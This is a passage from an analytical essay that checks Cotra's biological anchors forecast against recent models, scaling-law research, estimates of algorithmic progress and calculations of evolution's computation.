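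This counts slightly against the lifetime anchor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fifth of the anchor's probability lay below 5e26 FLOP. Ruling all of that out would reduce the anchor's weight from 5% to about 4%, with the remaining probability above 5e26 FLOP. Even this may be too large a reduction, because a disappointing run shows only that one way of using the compute didn't work. But these runs used better algorithms than those of 2020, so their 2020-equivalent compute was higher than their actual FLOP and reached further up the anchor's range.

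For the other anchors, total compute is almost no test at all, because their medians are so much higher.

The largest runs also suggest that total compute is a poor guide to ability when methods differ. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 trained on more data than any model before it but wasn't judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. An anchor that specifies only total compute can't account for such differences in method.

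### Parameters and synapses

If a parameter corresponds to one of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters, is 55 to 550 times smaller than a brain. Grok 4, with 3 trillion, is at least 30 times smaller. In 2023 TIME projected that AI systems could reach 100 trillion connections in less than five years, but the parameter counts in the table have grown far too slowly to reach that.

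Counting only active parameters makes the gap several times wider. The total parameter count is probably fairer to compare with synapses, though, because most synapses are also idle at any given moment.

All three neural network anchors assume a network of about 3e14 parameters, roughly 170 times GPT-4's total. GPT-4 doesn't prove that assumption wrong, because it wasn't transformative and a transformative model might need to be that big. But GPT-4 passed the bar exam and wrote working code with about 1% as many parameters as the brain has synapses, which would have surprised anyone who thought human-level skills required a brain-sized network. Smaller networks can do these things too. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024 along with its figures, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and does better than the original GPT-4 on most tests. By the rule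 of six, its training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3e24 FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's.

In Cotra's formula, a smaller network needs less computation per subjective second and also less data, so training compute falls faster than network size. With her exponent of 0.8, a network 100 times smaller needs about 100 × 40 = 4,000 times less training compute. The short-horizon median would fall from 1e31 to about 2.5e27 FLOP, which is only five times what Grok 4 used and well within the lifetime anchor's range. The medium- and long-horizon medians would fall to about 8e30 and 2.5e34 FLOP, still far out of reach.

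So the small size of these models weakens one assumption that the three anchors share, and weakens it equally for all three. It doesn't show how long the horizon has to be, which is the assumption on which the anchors differ. Cotra had also given smaller networks some probability within each anchor. Someone who accepts the evidence would mostly lower the medians of all three anchors, with less reason to change their relative weights.

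The comparison doesn't support the genome anchor. GPT-4 has 2,400 times as many parameters as that anchor implies, and it performs only two operations per active parameter at each step instead of millions. The evolution anchor doesn't specify a model size, so the comparison doesn't apply to it.

### Computation per subjective second

The third comparison is of how much computation each system performs while running. GPT-4 uses 2 × 2.8e11 = 5.6e11 FLOP to process a token. At a human reading pace of three tokens a second, this is about 1.7e12 FLOP per subjective second. That is about 600 times less than Cotra's central figure for the brain and 6,000 times less than the 1e16 she assumed for the neural network and genome anchors.

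The lifetime anchor fares better than the others in this comparison. GPT-4 is close to the small, quick-feedback model that Cotra considered when discussing that anchor and thought quite unlikely to be enough. GPT-4 shows that a network of this size can do more than many people expected, but not that it can do what the anchor requires.

With this figure it is possible to see how GPT-4 came to use 20 lifetimes of computation.

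| | A brain over 32 years | GPT-4's training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per subjective second | 1e15 | 1.7e12 | 600 times less |
| Subjective seconds of experience | 1e9 | 4.3e12 | 4,300 times more |
| Multiplier for the cost of learning | 1 (already included) | 3 | 3 times more |
| Total FLOP | 1e24 | 2.2e25 | About 20 times more |

OpenAI reached the lifetime anchor's compute total by training a network far smaller than the brain on thousands of times as much text as a person could read in a lifetime. The matching total is weak evidence because it is the product of network size and amount of training data, each of which differs from the human figure by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Runs of this kind don't test the other version of the lifetime anchor, in which a brain-sized model learns from about as much experience as a person has.

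How GPT-4's training data compares with a person's depends on the unit, because people learn from much more than text. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computing hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a person has taken in about 1e16 bits through the senses by the age of 30, mostly through the eyes. At his rate of 10 bits per token, GPT-4's training data comes to 1.3e14 bits, about 80 times less. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth still develop normal intelligence, so the bit count probably overstates how much useful experience a person gets.

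### Cannell's case for the lifetime total

In 2022, Cannell proposed that the ability of a well-designed brain or artificial network depends mainly on the total computation it has used for learning, which is its computation per step multiplied by the number of steps. He ranked 17 examples by this total. A roundworm's brain came to 1e11 operations, a honey bee's to 1e17, a cat's to 2e21 and a raven's to 2e22. GPT-3 came to 3e23 and a human brain to 1e25.

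His estimate for a human is ten times Cotra's. He started from about 2e14 synapses, each firing about once a second, and treated the resulting roughly 1e14 operations per second as equivalent to 1e16 FLOP per second of the dense calculations that AI chips perform. Over a billion seconds, that comes to 1e25 FLOP.

Language took up about a tenth of the brain in this scheme, or 1e24, and he argued that language models close to that level had abilities close to those of the brain's language areas. He also argued that the human brain is a primate brain with no special design, made larger and trained for longer, which then gained access through language to everything other people had learned.

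GPT-4 came out a few months later, trained with about twice the compute Cannell had estimated for a human lifetime. He called it "proto-AGI", an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said it had a wider range of knowledge and mental skills than any one person but was less able than a human expert to carry things out. He thought developers probably had enough compute already and mainly needed better software. Before GPT-4's release, he had put the chance of AGI by 2032 at about 75%.

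If Cannell is right, the lifetime anchor deserves far more than 5% weight, and the neural network anchors overestimate the computation needed. He argued the second point directly, saying that Cotra's formula would have predicted that image-recognition networks were far from primate-level vision when they had already reached it. That would be a serious problem for the formula, but he didn't show the calculation, and a sympathetic commenter asked to see it.

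Cannell's ranking relies on comparing the intelligence of animals and computer programs, and these comparisons are disputed. He placed VPT, an OpenAI network that plays Minecraft, somewhere between a cat and a raven. Rohin Shah rated it well below a cat, and persuaded Cannell to withdraw a claim that it played as well as trained people. Cannell put Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose network, close to a raven, while a commenter thought it less capable than a typical lizard. On Cannell's own figures, a lizard and a raven differ by a factor of 2,000 in computation, and a trend that allows for disagreements that large would fit many possible histories of AI.

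He also says that any single run with a brain's worth of compute has only a small chance of producing general intelligence, because the run needs a suitable design and training too. This is reasonable, and it explains why Grok 4 could use 50 times his estimate of a lifetime's compute without settling the question. Treating compute as one of several conditions is a weaker claim than the lifetime anchor makes.

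### Knowledge per connection

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, drew a different conclusion from the same gap in size, suggesting that the networks might have a better learning algorithm than the brain does. In May 2023 he put the brain at about 100 trillion connections and the models behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion, but said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). That October he told *60 Minutes*, as quoted by Digital Scholarship, that chatbots seemed to have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

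Taken literally, Hinton's claim that neural networks hold a hundred times the knowledge of a brain in a hundredth of the connections means that they store 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection. If so, there is little reason to think a transformative model needs as many parameters as a brain has synapses. This makes his argument the most direct challenge to the model size that the neural network anchors assume.

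Comparing GPT-4's parameters with the brain's synapses assumes that the two do the same job. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, argues that a synapse isn't equivalent to a parameter, because the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or a thousandth of a bit each. Cannell allows about five bits per synapse and gets 1e15 bits, 10,000 times as much. GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up about 3e13 bits, which gives it far more room for knowledge than a brain on Byrnes's estimate but far less on Cannell's.

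Other differences widen the gap. A brain removes connections it doesn't use, whereas engineers can often delete many of a trained network's parameters with little loss. If only the useful parameters count, GPT-4 is even smaller relative to a brain than 1.8 trillion suggests. The difference between parameters and synapses therefore doesn't justify assuming a brain-sized network. It makes the synapse count a poor guide to the right size, which could be larger or smaller. This is a problem for both Hinton's comparison and Cotra's choice of 3e14, because she derived that number from an estimate of the brain's computation that itself starts from synapses.

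Hinton's comparison also leaves out how much language each system has taken in. Cannell estimates that by age 30 a person has taken in the equivalent of about 6 billion tokens, including inner speech. GPT-4 trained on about 2,000 times as many. It has therefore stored hundreds of times more knowledge than a person in few connections, but it hasn't learned more from each token.

A network trained to predict a large share of everything people have written should know more than any person, but transformative AI also has to do work. GPT-4 knew a great deal about servers and software but failed to complete the longer jobs that ARC Evals gave it. Many of the brain's synapses may serve abilities that a count of facts would hardly measure, such as controlling a body or learning a new job in a few weeks. GPT-4's size is good evidence that storing knowledge takes far fewer than 3e14 parameters, but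 much weaker evidence about how many it takes to use that knowledge over a month of work.

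## Scaling experiments and the cost of a brain-sized network

The three neural network anchors depend on a rule for how much data a network needs as it grows. In 2020 that rule came from experiments on networks about 200,000 times smaller than Cotra's hypothetical brain-sized network. Researchers have since repeated the work with larger networks and found mistakes in the original experiments, so her inputs can now be checked one at a time.

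### How data needs grow with size

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's size, training data and compute to its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. As long as data was plentiful, doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%, whether the model was tiny or large.

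Their fits give two very different rules for how data should grow with model size. To keep a growing network from memorising its training text, the data has to grow as the parameters to the power 0.74, so a network eight times larger needs about five times as much text. The second rule is for getting the best model from a given amount of compute. By their estimates, most of any increase in compute should go towards a larger model. The best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the data only as compute to the power 0.27, so data grows as parameters to the power 0.37. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 is closer to the first rule. She also considered theoretical results suggesting that data should grow in proportion to parameters, and older experiments that pointed to even faster growth.

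Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind studied the same question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, using more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked the best model at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, so that plotting loss against size gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

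DeepMind then tested this result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, its earlier 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, or 20 tokens per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

It took longer to work out why the two groups had disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. The earlier group had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the earlier group's law and found that changing the schedule wasn't essential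 to closing the gap. Three other things accounted for it: the computation in the network's last layer, an overly long warm-up at the start of training, and optimiser settings that should have changed with the model's size. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the gap to the earlier group's leaving out the vocabulary parameters, which are a large share of a small network. The explanations overlap, and both papers support the Chinchilla law.

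Chinchilla's own analysis had an error too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph, by reading the colours of the dots, and fitted the formula again. The published version implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which didn't match the other two methods or the model DeepMind had actually trained. The fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

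Loss = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. It gives about 20 tokens per parameter, as the other methods do.

Work from 2026 leaves some doubt about whether 20 tokens per parameter is still the best ratio at larger scales. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that model size and data have the same exponent, about a third, so the best ratio stays constant as compute grows. It finds that Chinchilla's data fit this. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the ratio falls with compute, to between 20 and 40 at 2e25 FLOP. A formula of Chinchilla's form, fitted to the same runs, gives about 380 at that scale. Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about that much compute, used 39.

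### The short-horizon anchor, recalculated

At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 3e14 parameters needs 6e15 tokens. The rule of six from the previous section gives 6 × 3e14 × 6e15 = 1.1e31 FLOP, close to Cotra's median of 1e31 for the short-horizon anchor. The largest model in Hoffmann and colleagues' projections has 10 trillion parameters and takes 1.3e28 FLOP, slightly more than the median for the lifetime anchor. A brain-sized network is 30 times as large as that model and needs 30 times as much data, so it takes 900 times as much compute to train.

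Other ratios change the answer, though by less than the width of the anchor's range:

| Tokens per parameter | Basis | FLOP for 3e14 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, extended to this size | 7e30 |
| 20 | Chinchilla | 1e31 |
| 40 | High end of *Skaling*'s estimate at 2e25 FLOP | 2e31 |
| 380 | Chinchilla-style formula in *Skaling*, at 2e25 FLOP | 2e32 |

The agreement with Cotra is partly luck, because two differences largely cancel out. Her median scaling law gives only about 1e13 data points for a network of this size, well below the 6.5e14 that a K of 1,700 gives and some 600 times fewer than Chinchilla's 6e15 tokens. But each of her data points lasts 32 seconds, about 100 times as long as a person takes to read a token. If a model needed 32 seconds of text for every useful signal, and as many signals as Chinchilla needs tokens, training would take about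 1e33 FLOP. So 1e31 FLOP is the compute needed to train a brain-sized network to predict text with feedback on every token, which is about the shortest horizon there is.

The same correction raises the compute estimates for the longer-horizon anchors. With 20 signals per parameter, training the medium-horizon network would take about 1e36 FLOP, 30 times Cotra's median, and training the long-horizon network would take about 1e39 FLOP, 10 times Cotra's median. These estimates are probably too high. In later experiments with small reinforcement learning agents, the data needed was the sum of two parts, one that depended on the task and one that grew with the horizon. A longer horizon therefore multiplies the training compute by less than it does in Cotra's formula, at least when feedback isn't too rare.

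As soon as the Chinchilla paper appeared, a pseudonymous writer on language models asked in a forum post what it meant for the anchors (nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, replied that the data needed for training now seemed to grow in proportion to parameters instead of as their 0.8th power. For a transformative model 100,000 times larger than those of the day, that would make training ten times as expensive and delay the model by a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, thought the overall effect should be the opposite, since developers had just learned how to get the same performance at lower cost.

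nostalgebraist thought both were right. The discovery should bring transformative AI closer, but it pushes the anchors' forecast back, because the anchors fix the size of the network in advance. They wait for a model that is expensive enough to run, and they give no credit if smaller models keep getting better in the meantime. This is a real flaw in the neural network anchors. Chinchilla beat a network four times its size, and a sensible response to that is to lower one's estimate of how large a transformative model has to be. The post's author also pointed out that Cotra's range for the exponent had been wide enough to include proportional growth, so the correction was smaller than it looked.

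The corrected formula also suggests that a brain-sized network would be only slightly better at predicting text than existing models. No model can get below a loss of about 1.82, because text is partly unpredictable. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens would be about 0.6 above that floor, and one with the size and data of Llama 3.1 405B would be less than 0.08 above it. A brain-sized network of 3e14 parameters would be within 0.01 of it.

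That improvement seems too small to justify 1e31 FLOP, but the formula comes from runs thousands of times smaller than Llama's, and the loss floor is uncertain by 0.03. The last few hundredths of loss may also matter most. For example, getting the final line of a difficult proof right barely changes a model's average loss over a whole library, since most of the tokens are easy.

There may not be enough text for such a run. *Will We Run out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and a brain-sized network would need 20 times that. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but after that the benefit fades. Four passes would still supply only a fifth of what the network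 needs. Cotra treated compute as the bottleneck, but for the short-horizon anchor taken literally, data looks like at least as serious a problem.

### How fast algorithms have improved

Comparing the anchors with recent models requires an estimate of how much training methods have improved since 2020. Cotra said she had worked on this part of the forecast least. She mainly used *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown studied a single task, image classification. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. By 2019, networks needed 44 times less, which means that the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

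She then slowed this down to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for the image test but not for transformative AI, because no one had built any. She also capped the total savings from better algorithms at a factor of about 100 by the end of the century for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

The best-known estimate for language models is much faster. In Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used over 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is close to a threefold improvement each year, which would reach Cotra's limit of a 100-fold improvement over the century in a little over four years.

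In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander attributes the gap to the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while plenty remained to be found at the frontier. He considers this the main error in Cotra's forecast. He may well be right, but the threefold figure is an average over eleven years, and the anchors require the rate since 2020.

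In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gains had come from. Epoch's rate implies an improvement of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, which accounted for less than a factor of 10. Improvements they hadn't tested, estimated from other papers, added less than another factor of 10, leaving most of the implied improvement unexplained.

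Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. The researchers found much of the gain by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from modest for small models to enormous at the frontier. Extrapolating this trend brought their estimate of the total gain to about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

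The switch to transformers produced the largest gain in the period, but it happened before Cotra wrote her report. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so that gain can't be counted again when converting modern compute to its 2020 equivalent. The gains that don't depend on scale totaled less than 100-fold over eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year, which is near the fast end of Cotra's range.

Some improvements after 2020, however, save a larger share of compute at larger scales, and Chinchilla is one of them. According to the corrected formula, a better balance of size and data would have let DeepMind match Gopher with about half the compute. A brain-sized network built by Kaplan and colleagues' recipe, starting from GPT-3's proportions, would have had only about 5 trillion training tokens, and a well-balanced network could match it with about a thirtieth of the compute.

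Individual models offer a rough check. DeepSeek-V3 at least matches GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute, using methods a little over two years newer, which implies that algorithms became at least 2.2 times as efficient each year. The real figure is higher because DeepSeek-V3 is the better model. However, later developers can also reduce the compute they need by training on text that earlier models wrote, which is not an algorithmic improvement.

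*Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released from 2022 to 2025. Among the most capable models, compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance. Better methods mattered much more for smaller models, and a single company could release two models that differed more than 40-fold in efficiency. Treating efficiency gains as a steady annual rate therefore simplifies a quite erratic process.

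### Converting recent runs to 2020-equivalent FLOP

If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, a training run that uses methods t years newer than those of 2020 is equivalent to a run with 2020 methods and g^t times as much compute. With Epoch's rate of g = 3, and assuming GPT-4's methods are 2.5 years newer, GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP are equivalent to 2e25 × 3^2.5, or about 3e26 FLOP. At the same rate, a run of 5e26 FLOP with 2026 methods is equivalent to 5e26 × 3^6, or about 4e29 FLOP.

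| Assumed rate | Improvement per year | GPT-4 | A 5e26 run in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, halving every 3 years | 1.26 times | 4e25 | 2e27 |
| Cotra, halving every 2 years | 1.41 times | 5e25 | 4e27 |
| Gundlach and colleagues' ceiling for gains that don't depend on scale | 1.5 times | 6e25 | 6e27 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7 times | 7e25 | 1e28 |
| Epoch AI, language models | 3 times | 3e26 | 4e29 |

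GPT-4 falls short of the lifetime median of 1e28 at every rate, by a factor of about 30 at the fastest and about 280 at the slowest. So in 2023 it was reasonable to say that no one had yet tested the middle of the lifetime anchor's range.

By 2026 the choice of rate matters a great deal. At Cotra's rates, a 5e26 run is just below the lifetime median and more than three orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median. At Epoch's rate, it is about 36 times above the lifetime median and within a factor of 30 of the short-horizon median. Even at Epoch's rate, the run is almost four orders of magnitude below the genome median and almost five below the medium-horizon median. It is far below the long-horizon and evolution medians at any of these rates.

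At the fast rate, more than half of the lifetime anchor's probability would lie below the amount of compute developers have already used. That compute hasn't produced growth on the scale of the industrial revolution, so anyone who accepts the fast rate should count this as evidence against the anchor. Removing that part of the distribution would cut the anchor's weight from 5% to perhaps 2 or 3%, a larger reduction than actual FLOP justified. At Cotra's rates the reduction is smaller, because developers have passed less than half of the anchor's range.

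There are good reasons not to apply this mechanically. A few runs at a new scale don't amount to the two to five years of design work that Cotra's medians allow for. Epoch's rate is also measured on text prediction. A training method that cuts the compute needed for predicting text by nine tenths might cut the compute needed for learning to run a project by much more or much less, which was Cotra's original reason for being cautious. And a run equivalent to 4e29 FLOP in this sense only produces a model that predicts text about as well as 2020 methods would have with that much compute. The model isn't a brain-sized network, so coming close to 1e31 FLOP doesn't mean developers have nearly built what the short-horizon anchor describes.

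### How much text a person needs

The large-network version of the lifetime anchor assumes that the network can learn from about as much experience as a person has. Scaling laws offer little support for this assumption.

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, so by age 12 or 13 they have heard fewer than 100 million. (Cannell's figure of 6 billion tokens by age 30 is much higher because it covers more years and includes inner speech.) At about 1.3 tokens per word, 100 million words come to 1.3e8 tokens, and GPT-4 was trained on 100,000 times as many. By Chinchilla's rule, a network with 3e14 parameters should be trained on almost 50 million times as many tokens as the child hears.

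In these formulas, a larger network can't make up for too little data. Even if N is infinite, the corrected Chinchilla law leaves a term that depends on the data, which gives a loss of about 4.1 for 1.3e8 tokens read once. A model with only 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens would do better, at about 3.4. The formula is unreliable with so little data, and a learner can reread the same text many times, but it is still clear enough that the smaller model does better.

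The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tries to close the gap directly by inviting teams to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. The training text includes a lot of transcribed speech and children's books. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 30 entries. The winners used an improved version of BERT, a type of model that learns by filling in missing words, and did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams presented easy text before hard text, as one might with a child, but this mostly didn't help.

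The result is impressive, but the tests mainly cover grammar and basic comprehension. It suggests that a network can learn the structure of a language from about as many words as a child hears. It doesn't suggest that such a network could pass a bar exam or write software, which a 12-year-old couldn't do either. Much of the extra text that large models are trained on probably adds knowledge that a person would need decades of study to match.

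In the 2024 round, Hu, Mueller and colleagues found that entries that used more compute on the same words tended to score higher (*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*). This matters for the lifetime anchor because a brain also uses a lot of computation on each word it hears. If a brain runs at 1e15 FLOP per second, it uses about 3e14 FLOP in the time a person takes to read one token, while GPT-4 used about 1.7e12 FLOP per token in training.

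In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and studied how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. Using larger networks and more passes through the text eventually raised the loss, because the networks began to memorise. The researchers prevented this by setting weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, to 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. Extrapolated to unlimited compute, the combined methods matched a standard recipe that used about five times as much data.

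A fivefold saving is useful to companies that are running out of text, but it is small compared with a 100,000-fold gap, even allowing for what the models know that a child doesn't. The experiment was a single research project using small networks, so it doesn't show that fivefold is the limit. But a brain-sized network that learned from one lifetime of experience would need a much better learning method than anyone has demonstrated, as Cotra thought in 2020. This version of the lifetime anchor has gained no support since then. The evidence about data efficiency doesn't count for or against the other version, in which a small network reads far more than any person could.

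### Learning from the prompt

Some people think the comparison is unfair because a network starts without anything like a newborn's inheritance from evolution. Perhaps training should count as the network's evolution as well as its childhood. A person's learning would then be compared with what a trained model can pick up from its prompt. OpenAI's researchers had already shown that GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters.

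The most striking example is Gemini 1.5's translation of English into Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Google's Gemini Team (2024) put a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in Gemini's prompt, and the model then translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The prompt was around 250,000 tokens, roughly a day of continuous reading.

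*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's example sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar. A human student would presumably use both. Still, the model learned something useful from a few thousand sentences at most, which is not inefficient.

Models learn much more slowly when the information has to go into their parameters. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's chance of answering a factual question depends strongly on how many documents in its training data mention the answer. A person may remember a surprising fact after hearing it once. A model can use such a fact immediately if it is in the prompt, but will probably not retain it from a single document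 in training.

This distinction offers little support for the lifetime anchor. If training plays the role of evolution, it should not be compared with a lifetime's computation, and the anchor is unjustified even if its total is about right.

Cotra's case for the longer-horizon anchors rested largely on the compute needed to train an efficient learner, and she counted the lack of impressive results in meta-learning as evidence against the genome anchor. Yet models learned to learn quickly within a prompt as a by-product of predicting the next token, a task with a horizon of less than a second. The short-horizon anchor depends on this kind of transfer from short-horizon training to a longer-horizon skill, and seeing it happen lowers the probability that efficient learning must take thousands or millions of times more compute.

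So far, though, it covers only learning that fits inside a prompt. A model with a million-token context window can hold about as much text as a person could read in four days, and it loses what it learned once the prompt is gone. Someone starting a new job keeps learning for months, and that kind of learning might still require long training horizons.

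## Estimates of evolution's computation and the genome

The evolution and genome anchors both start from natural selection, the only process known to have produced animals that can keep learning for months. The evolution anchor is based on how much computation that process used, and the genome anchor on how much information it left in our DNA.

### Counting the worms

Cotra's evolution figure is the product of three numbers:

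1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP per second per animal = 1e41 FLOP

The length of time hardly matters, since even a full billion years, or about 3e16 seconds, would only triple the total.

The number of animals is also fairly certain. Cotra found estimates of between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes alive at any time. *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther) puts the number in surface soils alone at 4.4e20. But other small animals could matter as much as the worms. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the soil also contains about 1e19 arthropods, mostly mites and springtails. These would match the worms' computation if each had a million synapses; for comparison, a fruit fly has about 50 million. Including them might raise the total by an order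 of magnitude.

The computation per worm is much less certain. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra's 1e4 FLOP per second amounts to roughly one FLOP per synapse per second. Nobody knows whether that is right. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's review of criticisms of this anchor, gives a range of 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP per second for published estimates of the human brain. Any error in the FLOP per synapse changes the total by the same factor.

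But the choice to count only nervous systems matters more than any of the three inputs. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* estimates that if cells transcribed all the DNA on Earth at 30 bases per second, they would perform about 1e39 operations per second, which is 1e14 times Cotra's rate for all nervous systems. This is an upper bound, since even actively growing bacteria transcribe only about a quarter of their genes at once.

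A blog post, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, argues for counting everything, because what an animal learns dies with it and natural selection changes only the genes. On this view, there is no more reason to count an animal's brain than its heart or its surroundings. The post therefore counts atoms, using 1e28 per person, 1e10 people and a factor of 1e6 for other life and the environment. It assumes one operation per atom per second. Over 1e16 seconds, these factors multiply to 1e60 FLOP, though the post mistakenly gives 1e70. This is the computation required for a molecule-by-molecule copy of life on Earth, and it's hard to see why anyone would need one.

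### The environment, luck and better search

*A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) raises a more modest version of the same worry. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate a world as well as the brains in it. It isn't clear how detailed that world would have to be. Ahuja and Schmidt took two of Sempere's examples, the video game Minecraft and a simulation of the atmosphere, and estimated that running them for the whole of evolution would take 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP, both negligible next to 1e41.

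A single Minecraft world couldn't hold 1e21 worms, however. If the environment used as much compute as the worms, 1e25 FLOP per second, the total would only double. Spread over the Earth's surface, the environment's share would be about 2e12 FLOP per second for each 10-by-10-metre square, roughly what a good graphics card can do. If every worm needed its own simulated surroundings, at 1e11 FLOP per second each, the total would rise by seven orders of magnitude. Cotra's assumption that environments take little compute is easier to accept for text and simple games than for an evolving ecosystem.

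Earth may also have been lucky, as the researcher Ege Erdil explains in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. If evolution has run on a vast number of planets and produced intelligence on very few, only those few have anyone to estimate how much computation it took, and their totals may be unusually low.

Erdil estimated the correction using a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligent life depends on several very improbable steps. With N such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T grows as T^N. If the chance on a typical planet is 1 in 1e20, reaching roughly even odds takes 10^(20/N) times as long, which is 100 times for ten steps and about 2,000 times for six. Ahuja and Schmidt give his overall range as anything up to six orders of magnitude. But the correction could also be zero if most of what matters for general intelligence appeared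 during the change from apes to humans. In Hanson's model the hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, so that change was far too quick to have been one of them, and general intelligence would have depended little on luck.

Other considerations lower the estimate. Cotra points out that food and space determine how many animals are alive, so evolution probably used far more animals than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can still starve in a drought, and engineers could design cleaner tests. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, thought evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. No one has measured how much computation a better search would save. Cotra made no adjustment for these savings, hoping they would roughly offset whatever she had left out,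 and called this an "easy fudge".

### A check from energy

Erdil also estimated evolution's computation from physics, treating the whole Earth as a computer with an energy budget of 4e24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of outer space, the budget would pay for 1e47 erasures a year. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, he then made several deductions:

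- two to three orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four to five because real systems fall far short of the physical limit
- two to three because most of the energy does nothing for evolution
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

He was left with about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also gives 1e45 for the evolution anchor, which matches his figure, not Cotra's.

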